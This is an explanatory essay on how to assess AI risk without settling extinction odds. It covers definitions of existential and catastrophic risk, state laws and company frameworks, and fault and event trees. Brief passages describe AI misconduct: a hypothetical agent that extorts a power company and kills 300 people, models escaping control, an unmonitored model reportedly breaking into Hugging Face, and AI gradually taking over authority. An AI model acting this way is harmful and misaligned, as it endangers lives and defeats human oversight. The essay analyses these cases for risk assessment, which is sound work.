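# Assessing AI risk without first settling whether it is existential

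## What the dispute is about and what a risk assessment has to decide

AI risk assessment means working out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is, and what to do about it. Developers do this before they train or release a model, and some regulators now expect them to. People disagree about the larger question of whether AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Those on opposite sides often have to make a decision about the same model.

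Suppose a company has finished a model and set a release date, and two members of its safety committee, Ruth and Peter, have to vote on whether to release it. Ruth thinks there is a 0.01% chance that AI ever causes human extinction. Peter thinks the chance is 25%, which is 2,500 times higher. With roughly eight billion people alive, Ruth's estimate implies 800,000 expected deaths and Peter's implies two billion. The committee may not have to settle this disagreement before it can do anything else.

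Ruth's and Peter's figures are both guesses about the whole future of a technology, including systems that nobody has built yet. The vote is about the difference this one release makes, so their disagreement doesn't affect it, at least not straight away. Both would probably ask for much the same evidence: whether the model can help someone with no training make a dangerous pathogen, whether it can break into a hospital network unaided, how long its safeguards hold against a determined user, and whether its behaviour changes when nothing in the task looks like a test. Ruth wants to know because an epidemic would be terrible whether or not it threatened humanity's survival. Peter agrees, and also suspects that the same abilities lead to something worse.

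People who disagree about the size of the risk may still vote differently. Someone who puts it at 25% will want a larger safety margin and worry more about what the tests missed. But both sides would be arguing over the same findings, which would be an improvement.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think that much of the danger from the most capable models could come from a small number of these "go/no-go" decisions. They point out that a company that goes ahead has accepted some level of risk, even if it has never set a limit. Their example is a release that adds 0.01% to the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. This is the kind of number a release decision needs, and although it matches Ruth's figure, it measures something quite different.

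The case of Ruth and Peter has a real parallel. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written jointly by forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect gradual change like that from earlier technologies. The two groups still agreed that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, that developers should be transparent, that there should be independent audits, and that governments should be able to track what is going on.

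The two percentages may not describe the same event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the "doom" in "P(doom)" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability. Surveys that collect such figures have the same problem.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The concept of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they would affect and how severely, and calls them existential only if they would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but would not count, because humanity could recover. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divides existential risks into four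 kinds. Humanity might go extinct early, or survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest productive power that is feasible. It might also reach maturity in an irreparably bad form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes a collapse with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out, but excludes new dark ages that humanity would recover from.

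The philosopher Hilary Greaves tried to make the idea exact. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compared four approaches:

- Extinction: the premature end of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This is clear, but it leaves out a permanent world dictatorship.
- Lost value: an event that in fact costs humanity a large fraction of the value of its future. Nobody can be sure beforehand which events qualify.
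- Lost expected value: the same, except that the loss is in the probability-weighted average over possible futures.
- Lost potential, as in Bostrom and Ord. If "potential" means the best future still possible, hardly anything ever destroys it, because some minute chance of recovery nearly always remains. Greaves concludes that the workable reading of "potential" amounts to expected value.

Her preferred version is the permanent loss of a large fraction of expected value, and the size condition fits on one line. Write V for the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, V(C) for its expected value if event C happened, and V(X) for its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. Then C is large enough to count when

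V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X))

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. Set V at 100 and V(X) at 0, with α at 90%. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow, and nothing of worth unless it falls, leaves an expected value of about 1. The loss is 99, so it qualifies.

These definitions differ in borderline cases but are close enough for practical use. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is the broader category and includes any risk of very large harm, though laws and companies set different thresholds for how large that harm must be.

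### Why "permanent" is hard to observe

Calling a catastrophe "permanent" is a claim about all of later history, which nobody voting on whether to release an AI system can check. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that AI has locked in. Only the inner circle knows that it is locked in, so everyone else organises a resistance and rationally goes on hoping, although the catastrophe has already happened.

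In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) consider a regime that leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. This seems to count as an existential catastrophe, since people have all the same reasons to avoid it as one with no escape. Yet the label seems odd if humanity later escapes. They conclude that potential "isn't binary", and they too define existential catastrophe by lost expected value.

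That repairs the definition but gives an assessor nothing to measure. Someone still has to put probabilities on recovery over centuries and decide how much each possible future is worth. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics may not treat extinction as an enormous loss, and that views which put the relief of suffering far above happiness are less likely to count it as bad at all. Ruth and Peter could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about what was at stake. Experience won't settle the matter either because, as Bostrom argued in 2002, we can't learn by trial and error from an event of this kind.

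Existential risk is still a useful category. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents all future generations from existing. If Parfit was right, counting only present deaths leaves out most of the loss from extinction.

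But that last step comes at the end of a long route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe one in which a hazard has real effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then recovery fails too. They insist that each step needs its own evidence, so proof that AI could cause severe disruption is not proof that it could cause extinction. Most of what a company can test before a release bears on the early steps, which existential and ordinary disasters share. This is the main reason to expect Ruth and Peter to want the same tests. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe an exception, in which people might hand over authority to AI systems bit by bit until they cannot take it back, with no disaster on the way, and an assessor who counted only deaths would miss this.

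### The parts of a risk

Most of the vocabulary is older than AI. A hazard is a source of possible harm. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses a sea crossing to distinguish hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small on the Queen Elizabeth. A model's skill at finding flaws in software is a hazard in this sense, and access controls and monitoring reduce the risk, as the larger ship does.

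Severity is how much harm an outcome does, in a stated unit such as deaths or dollars. Likelihood is the probability of the outcome, usually per year. Expected harm is each outcome's probability times its severity, summed over all outcomes. For a single outcome, TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives it as E(d) = p × d, in units such as euros per year. The baseline is the expected harm without the AI system, and uplift is the increase the system causes.

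Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose that a certain kind of attack kills 1,000 people when it succeeds.

| Situation | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no release | 0.5% | 5 |
| Release without safeguards | 0.8% | 8 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.6% | 6 |

The uplift is three expected deaths a year without safeguards and one with them. Ruth and Peter can argue about every entry. Ruth might say the baseline is too low because the instructions are already in libraries, and Peter might say the safeguards will not last a month, but neither argument involves extinction.

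The choice of baseline can be misleading, though. If each developer includes its rivals' released models in the baseline, each can truthfully report a small uplift while the total uplift keeps rising.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. The answers for each scenario form a triplet of the scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets.

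They disliked the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability and consequence". In the example above, releasing without safeguards adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of 1,000 deaths, or three expected deaths a year. A 3-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected value, but hardly anyone would call it the same risk. So they kept the full curve, which shows the chance of damage above each level, and warned that reducing it to one number loses a great deal of information. This matters for AI because much of the dispute is about the far end of the curve, where the damage is greatest.

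Kaplan and Garrick account for scenarios that nobody has thought of by adding a category called "other" to the list and giving it a probability. The evidence for that probability is that no such scenario has happened in all the years of operation so far. This evidence carries some weight for reactors, which have many plant-years on record, but much less for a new AI model. People like Peter would probably put most of their worry in the "other" category.

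A common objection is that one cannot give probabilities for events with no track record. Kaplan and Garrick reply that probability measures a state of knowledge, which is distinct from frequency. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident that it will happen as you would be of drawing one of the first 632 coupons from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. They argue that when data are insufficient, there is nothing to use but probability. They also held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probabilities. The dispute over AI extinction is a difficult case for that claim, since the two sides disagree despite having read many of the same papers.

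Their last point bears most directly on the vote. A risk can be judged acceptable only as part of an option, together with that option's benefits and drawbacks. The committee therefore has to compare a full release with the alternatives, such as releasing only to vetted customers, delaying for better safeguards, or not releasing at all. The assessment has to show how the risk differs between them.

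### Three ways to carry out an assessment

Pathway-based assessment starts from the chain of events between a hazard and a harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses such chains to find measures that would break a particular link. The methods come largely from nuclear and aerospace engineering. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and an event tree works forwards from a first failure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, warn that these tools depend on engineers specifying the failures in advance, which makes them a poor fit for general-purpose systems in open-ended settings. Jackson, Raman and colleagues also find no consensus yet on the state of the art.

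Capability thresholds skip most of the chain. A developer names a level of ability, such as giving a novice real help in building a biological weapon, and commits to further safeguards once a model reaches it. Several leading companies already do this. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities easier to evaluate than risk, but say it is unclear whether the companies' thresholds keep risk to an acceptable level. With a threshold, the committee knows when to act but not how much harm will remain afterward.

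Expected-harm standards start from the amount of harm society will tolerate. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Strictly, these standards limit the probability of a fixed outcome, so severity is accounted for in the choice of outcome. Koessler and colleagues call such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to check, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. For now, they recommend using these limits to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

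### Two tests for a method

One test is tractability, meaning whether a competent team can carry out the method with the evidence, time and money it has. The other is agreement, which here means that people with different views accept the result, even when it goes against them. For example, Ruth would have to accept a finding that delayed the release, and Peter would have to accept one that allowed it.

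A method can pass one test and fail the other. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is highly tractable because training compute is easy to measure, even early in development. But Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, and it seems unlikely that the threshold would change Ruth's or Peter's vote. A direct estimate of the probability of extinction does badly on both tests.

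## Choosing the outcome: whether "existential" and "catastrophic" help

Before Ruth and Peter can compare the options for their release, the committee has to decide which outcomes to assess. Any model with millions of users will do some harm, and nobody has time to study all of it. Laws and company policies usually give the worst outcomes a name, such as "catastrophic risk" or "severe harm", and require extra work on them. The names sound alike, but the amounts of harm they refer to can differ by a factor of a hundred.

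### The definitions in use

Three American states now share one definition. California came first, with *California SB 53* (2025), which covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A catastrophic risk under this law has to meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's building, storing, using or deploying of the model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
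- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or more than $1 billion of property is lost or damaged.
- The harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

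Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an attack that killed nobody but put 60 people in intensive care would qualify. The law excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from information already available, in much the same form, from something other than a general-purpose AI model.

This wording affects what developers must disclose. Any developer with annual revenue above $500 million has to publish a frontier safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a summary of the results of its risk assessments.

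New York first passed its RAISE Act with a different term and then switched to California's, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same conditions as California's law almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the definition Illinois enacted "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

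The EU's AI Act, and the code of practice that helps companies comply with it, use the term "systemic risk" and set no threshold for it in deaths or dollars. The term roughly covers the risk that the most capable general-purpose models could significantly affect the EU market, through their reach or harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold than the states do. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version (OpenAI, 2023) used the term "catastrophic risks" instead. The wording may change again, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework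 to classify the company's Astra model.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. It also covers "severe harm", but here the term includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. "Severe harm" can therefore start at about 50 deaths in one OpenAI document and at thousands in the other. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

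Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets no numerical threshold for catastrophic risk. It uses the term in its "plain meaning", for the most severe harms that advanced AI could do, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition and deals with laws like California's in separate documents. The closest the policy comes to a threshold is a footnote on new chemical and biological weapons, where the concern is with events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

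### One event under each definition

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to extort money from an electricity company and then stops paying attention. The agent shuts down a regional grid during a cold spell. Three hundred people die, and ruined equipment and burst pipes cost $2 billion. Most of these definitions cover risks, not events, so the question is whether a foreseeable risk of this event would meet them.

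| Definition | Amount of harm | Does the event count? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property | Yes |
| OpenAI's governance framework, "systemic risk" | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property | Yes |
| EU, "systemic risk" | No number | Probably, but it is a matter of judgement |
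| OpenAI's preparedness framework, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No number | Almost certainly not |
| Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects | No |

Small changes to the story can affect whether the laws apply. If the criminal had stayed at the keyboard and approved every step, the state laws would probably not cover the attack, even though the harm would be the same, because a human would have been overseeing it and the model would not have escaped anyone's control. The state laws also would not cover a model whose bad medical advice killed 300 people one at a time, since there would be no single incident. An AI campaign that swung a national election would fall outside all three laws because it needn't kill anyone or damage any property, whereas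 OpenAI lists "harmful manipulation" among its systemic risks.

### What the labels are for

The main argument for having a label is that attention is limited. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Without a rule like this, a safety team would probably spend its time on whatever its members happened to worry about, and even specialists worry about different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and only 26.8% of them put the most commonly chosen risk among their top three concerns.

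A label can also indicate that a harm is irreversible. "Existential" does this by definition, and the company policies do it in weaker forms. OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if its harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and Anthropic asks whether an AI system could carry out sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The three state laws have no test for reversibility, so a $1.1 billion loss that insurers reimburse within a year counts the same as a permanent one.

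Finally, labels make it easier to justify measures that would otherwise look absurd. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until suitable safeguards are specified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training. It also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% more computing. It is hard to imagine a company accepting such measures for a risk it had labelled "other issues".

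The same episode shows how a label can fail, because special measures for severe risks only help with models already recognised as severe risks. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and no such monitoring was running on it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

### The case against the labels

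Critics complain that these categories cannot be tested. This is largely true of "existential", since nobody can check in advance that a loss would be permanent. The state definitions do much better, because deaths can be counted against a threshold of 50. But the threshold covers only part of the definition, and lawyers could argue for years over whether a risk was "foreseeable and material" or whether a model "materially contributed".

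Anthropic's plain-language definition is harder to apply than the state definitions, because sensible people could easily disagree about whether a run on several large banks fundamentally destabilises global systems. In its favour, a general description can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, and a company won't be tempted to design around it. Those seem fair reasons to use such wording when deciding what to investigate, but they are poor reasons to use it when deciding whether a release passes.

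The cut-offs are also arbitrary, and they imply exchange rates between casualties and damage that presumably nobody intended. An analysis for the California State Assembly of an earlier draft of SB 53 puts the threshold at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, and a later Assembly analysis puts it at more than 50. The $1 billion threshold for damage did not change. If one reads the two halves of the definition as equally bad, the earlier draft treated one casualty as equivalent to $10 million in damage, and the final law treats one as equivalent to $20 million. The same calculation for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, taking "thousands" as 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion, gives $100 million per casualty.

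Defenders can answer that every legal limit is arbitrary in this way. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour works because everyone knows what it is, even though drivers' reflexes don't change at exactly that speed. By this standard, it matters more that California, New York and Illinois agreed on a number than which number they chose. This defense would be more convincing if the companies used the states' threshold in their own policies and if someone were responsible for reviewing it. SB 53 requires an annual review of several definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk.

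A more practical worry is that people will neglect harms just below the threshold. Suppose the same fault in a drug-dosing system kills 40 people in each of ten separate incidents. None of those 400 deaths would count towards a catastrophic risk in California, but 51 deaths in one qualifying incident would. Even someone who cares only about the largest harms could be wrong to neglect the smaller ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI may make other existential risks worse. It proposes mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are.

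OpenAI replies that its other safety measures address many harms below the bar, and Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects. California's answer is better because its reporting rules cover much smaller harms than its definition does. A developer must report a loss of control, or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), if it causes any death or bodily injury. These rules still wouldn't cover the drug-dosing system, because nobody lost control of it.

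People also interpret the words themselves differently. A 2023 *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* describes similar impatience in the *Washington Post*, where critics compared the concern to a religion. Experts don't agree on the meaning of "catastrophic" either, and may not notice when they are discussing different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that people rule it out as impossible. Another said the mistake was to think it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harm to society.

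Changing the vocabulary might help engage the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public engagement, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. But several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which is a different aim from assessing a model, and a message that gets attention can still mislead people about where the harm is.

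A release assessment would lose little by dropping "existential", provided that it records elsewhere whether the harm could be undone. It can keep "catastrophic" as a heading for the risks to look at first, but no vote should depend on either word.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think the labels do harm because attention to extinction takes time away from biased software, fake pornography and lost jobs. In one version of this argument, set out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and this distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment doesn't obviously make people ignore present harms.

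The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

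The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

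One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this difference just missed the usual standard for significance (P = 0.051). The result did not recur in the third, larger experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. With 69 registered hypotheses across the three experiments, one or two odd results are to be expected.

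So reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about other harms, at least in the next few minutes. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but not much evidence about organisations, where the complaint is strongest. A safety team of ten can worry about both kinds of harm, but writing a report on one leaves less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

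Ruth could reasonably accept the survey results and still ask how many of the committee's staff will work on harms below the line, which is a budget question the company can answer.

### Writing an outcome that two people would classify alike

The committee can write down the event it wants to avoid instead of arguing about whether an event would be "catastrophic". The description should be specific enough that Ruth and Peter could apply it separately to the same case and reach the same answer. It must include five details.

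- Unit: deaths, injuries, dollars, or something else that people can count. Small differences matter here. California counts damage to property, whereas OpenAI's severe harm counts economic damage, so a week of lost business might count under one and not the other. If injuries count, the description should say how bad they have to be.
- Size: a number, with "at least" or "more than" in front of it. "Thousands" is too vague, because Ruth may read it as 2,000 and Peter as 5,000. The number will be arbitrary, so the committee should also record harms at, say, a tenth of that size, to see what it is leaving out.
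- Time period: both how long the assessment looks ahead and how long after an event the counting goes on. The state definitions give neither. A radiological weapon might kill 20 people in a month and 200 over the following decades, and the two assessors need to know which figure to use.
- Causal contribution of the AI: how much of the harm would have happened anyway. California asks whether the developer "materially" contributed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts this with the RAISE Act as first proposed, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower test. Neither phrase gives an amount. It is clearer to count only the uplift, with the tools available on a fixed date as the baseline.
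- Reversibility: whether things could go back to how they were, by when, and with what means. Every death is irreversible, so this has to be about something else, such as the electricity supply, the banking system or an elected government.

The fixed date also keeps rivals' newer models out of the baseline. OpenAI's framework compares some abilities with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's footnote on expert help suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. California gets a similar result with a different rule, under which a company can't excuse providing dangerous information by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot also provides it.

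A complete outcome might read: "Within two years of release, a single fault or campaign involving this model causes at least 100 more deaths than would have occurred with the tools available on December 31, 2023, counting deaths up to one year after the first. Assessors separately record whether the affected services could return to normal within five years, using means that exist today." The numbers are illustrative.

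The committee can test the description before relying on it. Someone writes ten short cases, most of them borderline, and Ruth and Peter classify them separately. The attack on the electricity grid would count, whether or not the criminal was operating the model at the time, as long as the criminal could not have carried it out with the older tools. The drug-dosing system would also count, because one fault caused all 400 deaths, provided they fall within the year and the patients would otherwise have lived. Where the two answers differ, the committee should find out whether Ruth and Peter read the words differently or believe different things about the case. If they read the words differently, they can rewrite the description. If they disagree about what the criminal could have done without the model, rewriting won't resolve it, but they now know which evidence to look for.

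The gradual handover of authority that Sienicki and Sienicki describe needs its own outcome and unit. Peter might propose: "A national government can no longer carry out its main legal duties for 30 days with its AI systems switched off." Ruth may think this will never happen, but she and Peter would agree on whether it had happened.

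## Tracing the routes from a model's abilities to harm

Once Ruth and Peter agree on an outcome to avoid, they have to work out how their model could cause it. An ability does no harm by itself. Even if a model is good at finding software flaws, somebody still has to want to exploit one, choose a target and get past its defences. A risk pathway lists these steps in order.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists what a pathway should name: the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between (including what people do), the points where a safeguard might work or fail, and the final harm. Safeguards are the easiest part to forget. A pathway without them describes only how things go wrong and gives the committee nothing to change.

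### An extortion attack, step by step

Suppose the committee worries that criminals will use its model to break into the networks of mid-sized firms, lock their files and demand payment. Criminals already do this without AI, so the question is what the model would add.

| Step | What happens | What the model might change | How a defender could break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Criminals choose a firm and try to get in | More people can try, and each can try more firms | The developer checks its customers and closes criminals' accounts |
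| Entry | They gain access to one computer or account | Deceptive messages become more convincing, and known flaws quicker to find | The firm fixes flaws promptly and asks for a second proof of identity at login |
| Spread | They reach the systems the firm depends on | Less skilled criminals can find their way around an unfamiliar network | The firm separates its systems and watches for unusual activity |
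| Damage | The firm loses its files and stops work | The criminals can handle more victims at once | The firm keeps backups that an intruder cannot reach |

The committee still has to test the guesses in the third column. Jackson and colleagues describe models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in which uplift can occur in four places: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the size of the harm. The mix varies by type of attack, which affects which safeguard is worth having. If an AI model mainly helps existing gangs attack more firms, limiting how much one account can do might help. If it mainly brings in beginners, the developer would do better to find out what beginners can't do alone and make the model refuse to help with that.

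### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backward from the harm, known as the top event. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, set out the method for American nuclear regulators, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes their book as the leading technical source on it. At each level the analyst asks what would have to happen for the event above to occur. An AND gate means that all the events below it are necessary, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Here is a small tree for the extortion example:

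- A firm stops work for a week (AND)
  - A: criminals attempt an attack
  - They get in (OR)
    - E1: an employee falls for a deceptive message
    - E2: the firm has left a known flaw unfixed
  - They spread (OR)
    - S1: the firm keeps all its systems on one open network
    - S2: the criminals obtain an administrator's password
  - B: the firm cannot restore its files from backups

With a multiplication sign for AND and a plus sign for OR, the top event is

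A × (E1 + E2) × (S1 + S2) × B

Multiplying this out gives four combinations: A-E1-S1-B, A-E1-S2-B, A-E2-S1-B and A-E2-S2-B. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, because each is enough to cause the top event but would not be if any part were missing. B appears in all four, so working backups would block every route, while teaching employees to spot deceptive messages would block only the two that contain E1.

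That conclusion depends on the choice of top event. Backups don't protect a firm from attackers who threaten to publish its customers' records. If the committee also cares about that harm, it needs another tree for it.

An event tree runs forward and splits each time a safeguard could work or fail. This one starts when an intruder gets into one computer:

| Does the firm notice in time? | Do separate systems contain the intruder? | Do the backups work? | Result |
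|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | | | One computer to clean |
| No | Yes | | One department loses a day |
| No | No | Yes | The firm spends several days restoring files |
| No | No | No | The firm stops work for a week or more |

Three yes-or-no questions could produce eight branches, but here there are only four, because the later questions don't arise once a safeguard has worked.

A fault tree is better when the committee knows which harm it wants to prevent and needs to find the causes. An event tree is better when it knows the first event but not the consequences, for example if someone steals the model's weights or publishes a way to bypass its refusals. An event tree also includes the smaller harms, which a fault tree leaves out.

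Analysts of complex systems often use event trees and fault trees together. Touzet and colleagues describe event trees in which each safeguard has its own fault tree, so the question "Do the backups work?" would lead to a list of reasons they might not. A bow-tie diagram puts a critical event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For an AI agent that escapes human control, Touzet and colleagues put safeguards on both sides, with testing and limits on computing power on the left and internationally coordinated shutdown plans on the right.

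### Searching for hazards systematically

Neither kind of tree tells anyone which harm or first event to start with. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, object that assessors keep returning to the same few well-known risks. Their alternative is to go through the system one "aspect" at a time. The aspects fall into four categories: capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as biology or computer security; affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act; and impact domains, meaning the parts of individual life, society and the natural world that could suffer. For each aspect, the search goes roughly like this:

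1. Suppose that this aspect is as strong as it could plausibly be in this system, with everything else held fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis.
2. Consider harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something nobody should want, and from incompetence, where it fails at something useful. The two can combine. A criminal's agent might be skilled at breaking into networks but bad at telling them apart, and shut down a hospital's supplier by mistake.
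3. Build a chain from the aspect to a harm. Working forward, the assessor might go from advanced reasoning to the exploitation of a software flaw, and from there to a failure of critical infrastructure. Working backward from mass manipulation, the assessor might find that it needs detailed psychological modelling, which in turn needs strong reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.
4. Ask how the harm could grow or change as it moves through society.
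5. Estimate severity and likelihood in broad bands, and write down the evidence and assumptions.

In deeper assessments, the assessor also looks for combinations of aspects. For example, logical reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a system could together allow an attack that would not be possible with only two of them.

For Step 4, the most unusual part, Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 "propagation operators", which are ways for a risk to spread or get worse. In their medical example, an AI system makes biased diagnoses. The small harms add up, other healthcare providers adopt similar models with the same bias, and doctors adapt their practice to the system, until whole groups of patients are worse off. In the extortion example, the operator to worry about might be correlation. If thousands of criminals ask the same model for help, many may exploit the same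 flaw in the same week, which could overwhelm the firms that repair networks.

The method gives up depth for breadth, which seems reasonable for a first search. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. But when they described the method's workbook, it was an early version in its first user tests, and they left full case studies for later. Expert reviewers liked the tracing in both directions, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the method finds routes other methods miss. In a comparison of assessment methods, Wisakanto and colleagues rate theirs high for coverage and low for enforcing objectivity, so two competent teams could produce quite different maps.

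### A quicker, qualitative map

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* requires much less work. It covers six classes of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. It describes each class on seven dimensions, which are shown here for two of the classes.

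| Dimension | Question | Cyberattack | Geopolitical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does someone mean to do harm? | Yes | No |
| Competency | Does the harm come from ability or from failure? | Ability | Varies |
| Entity | Do humans or AI systems cause it? | Varies | Varies |
| Polarity | Is one agent responsible, or several interacting? | One | Varies |
| Linearity | Is there a simple chain of causes? | Yes | No |
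| Reach | Who suffers? | Those directly involved | Outsiders too |
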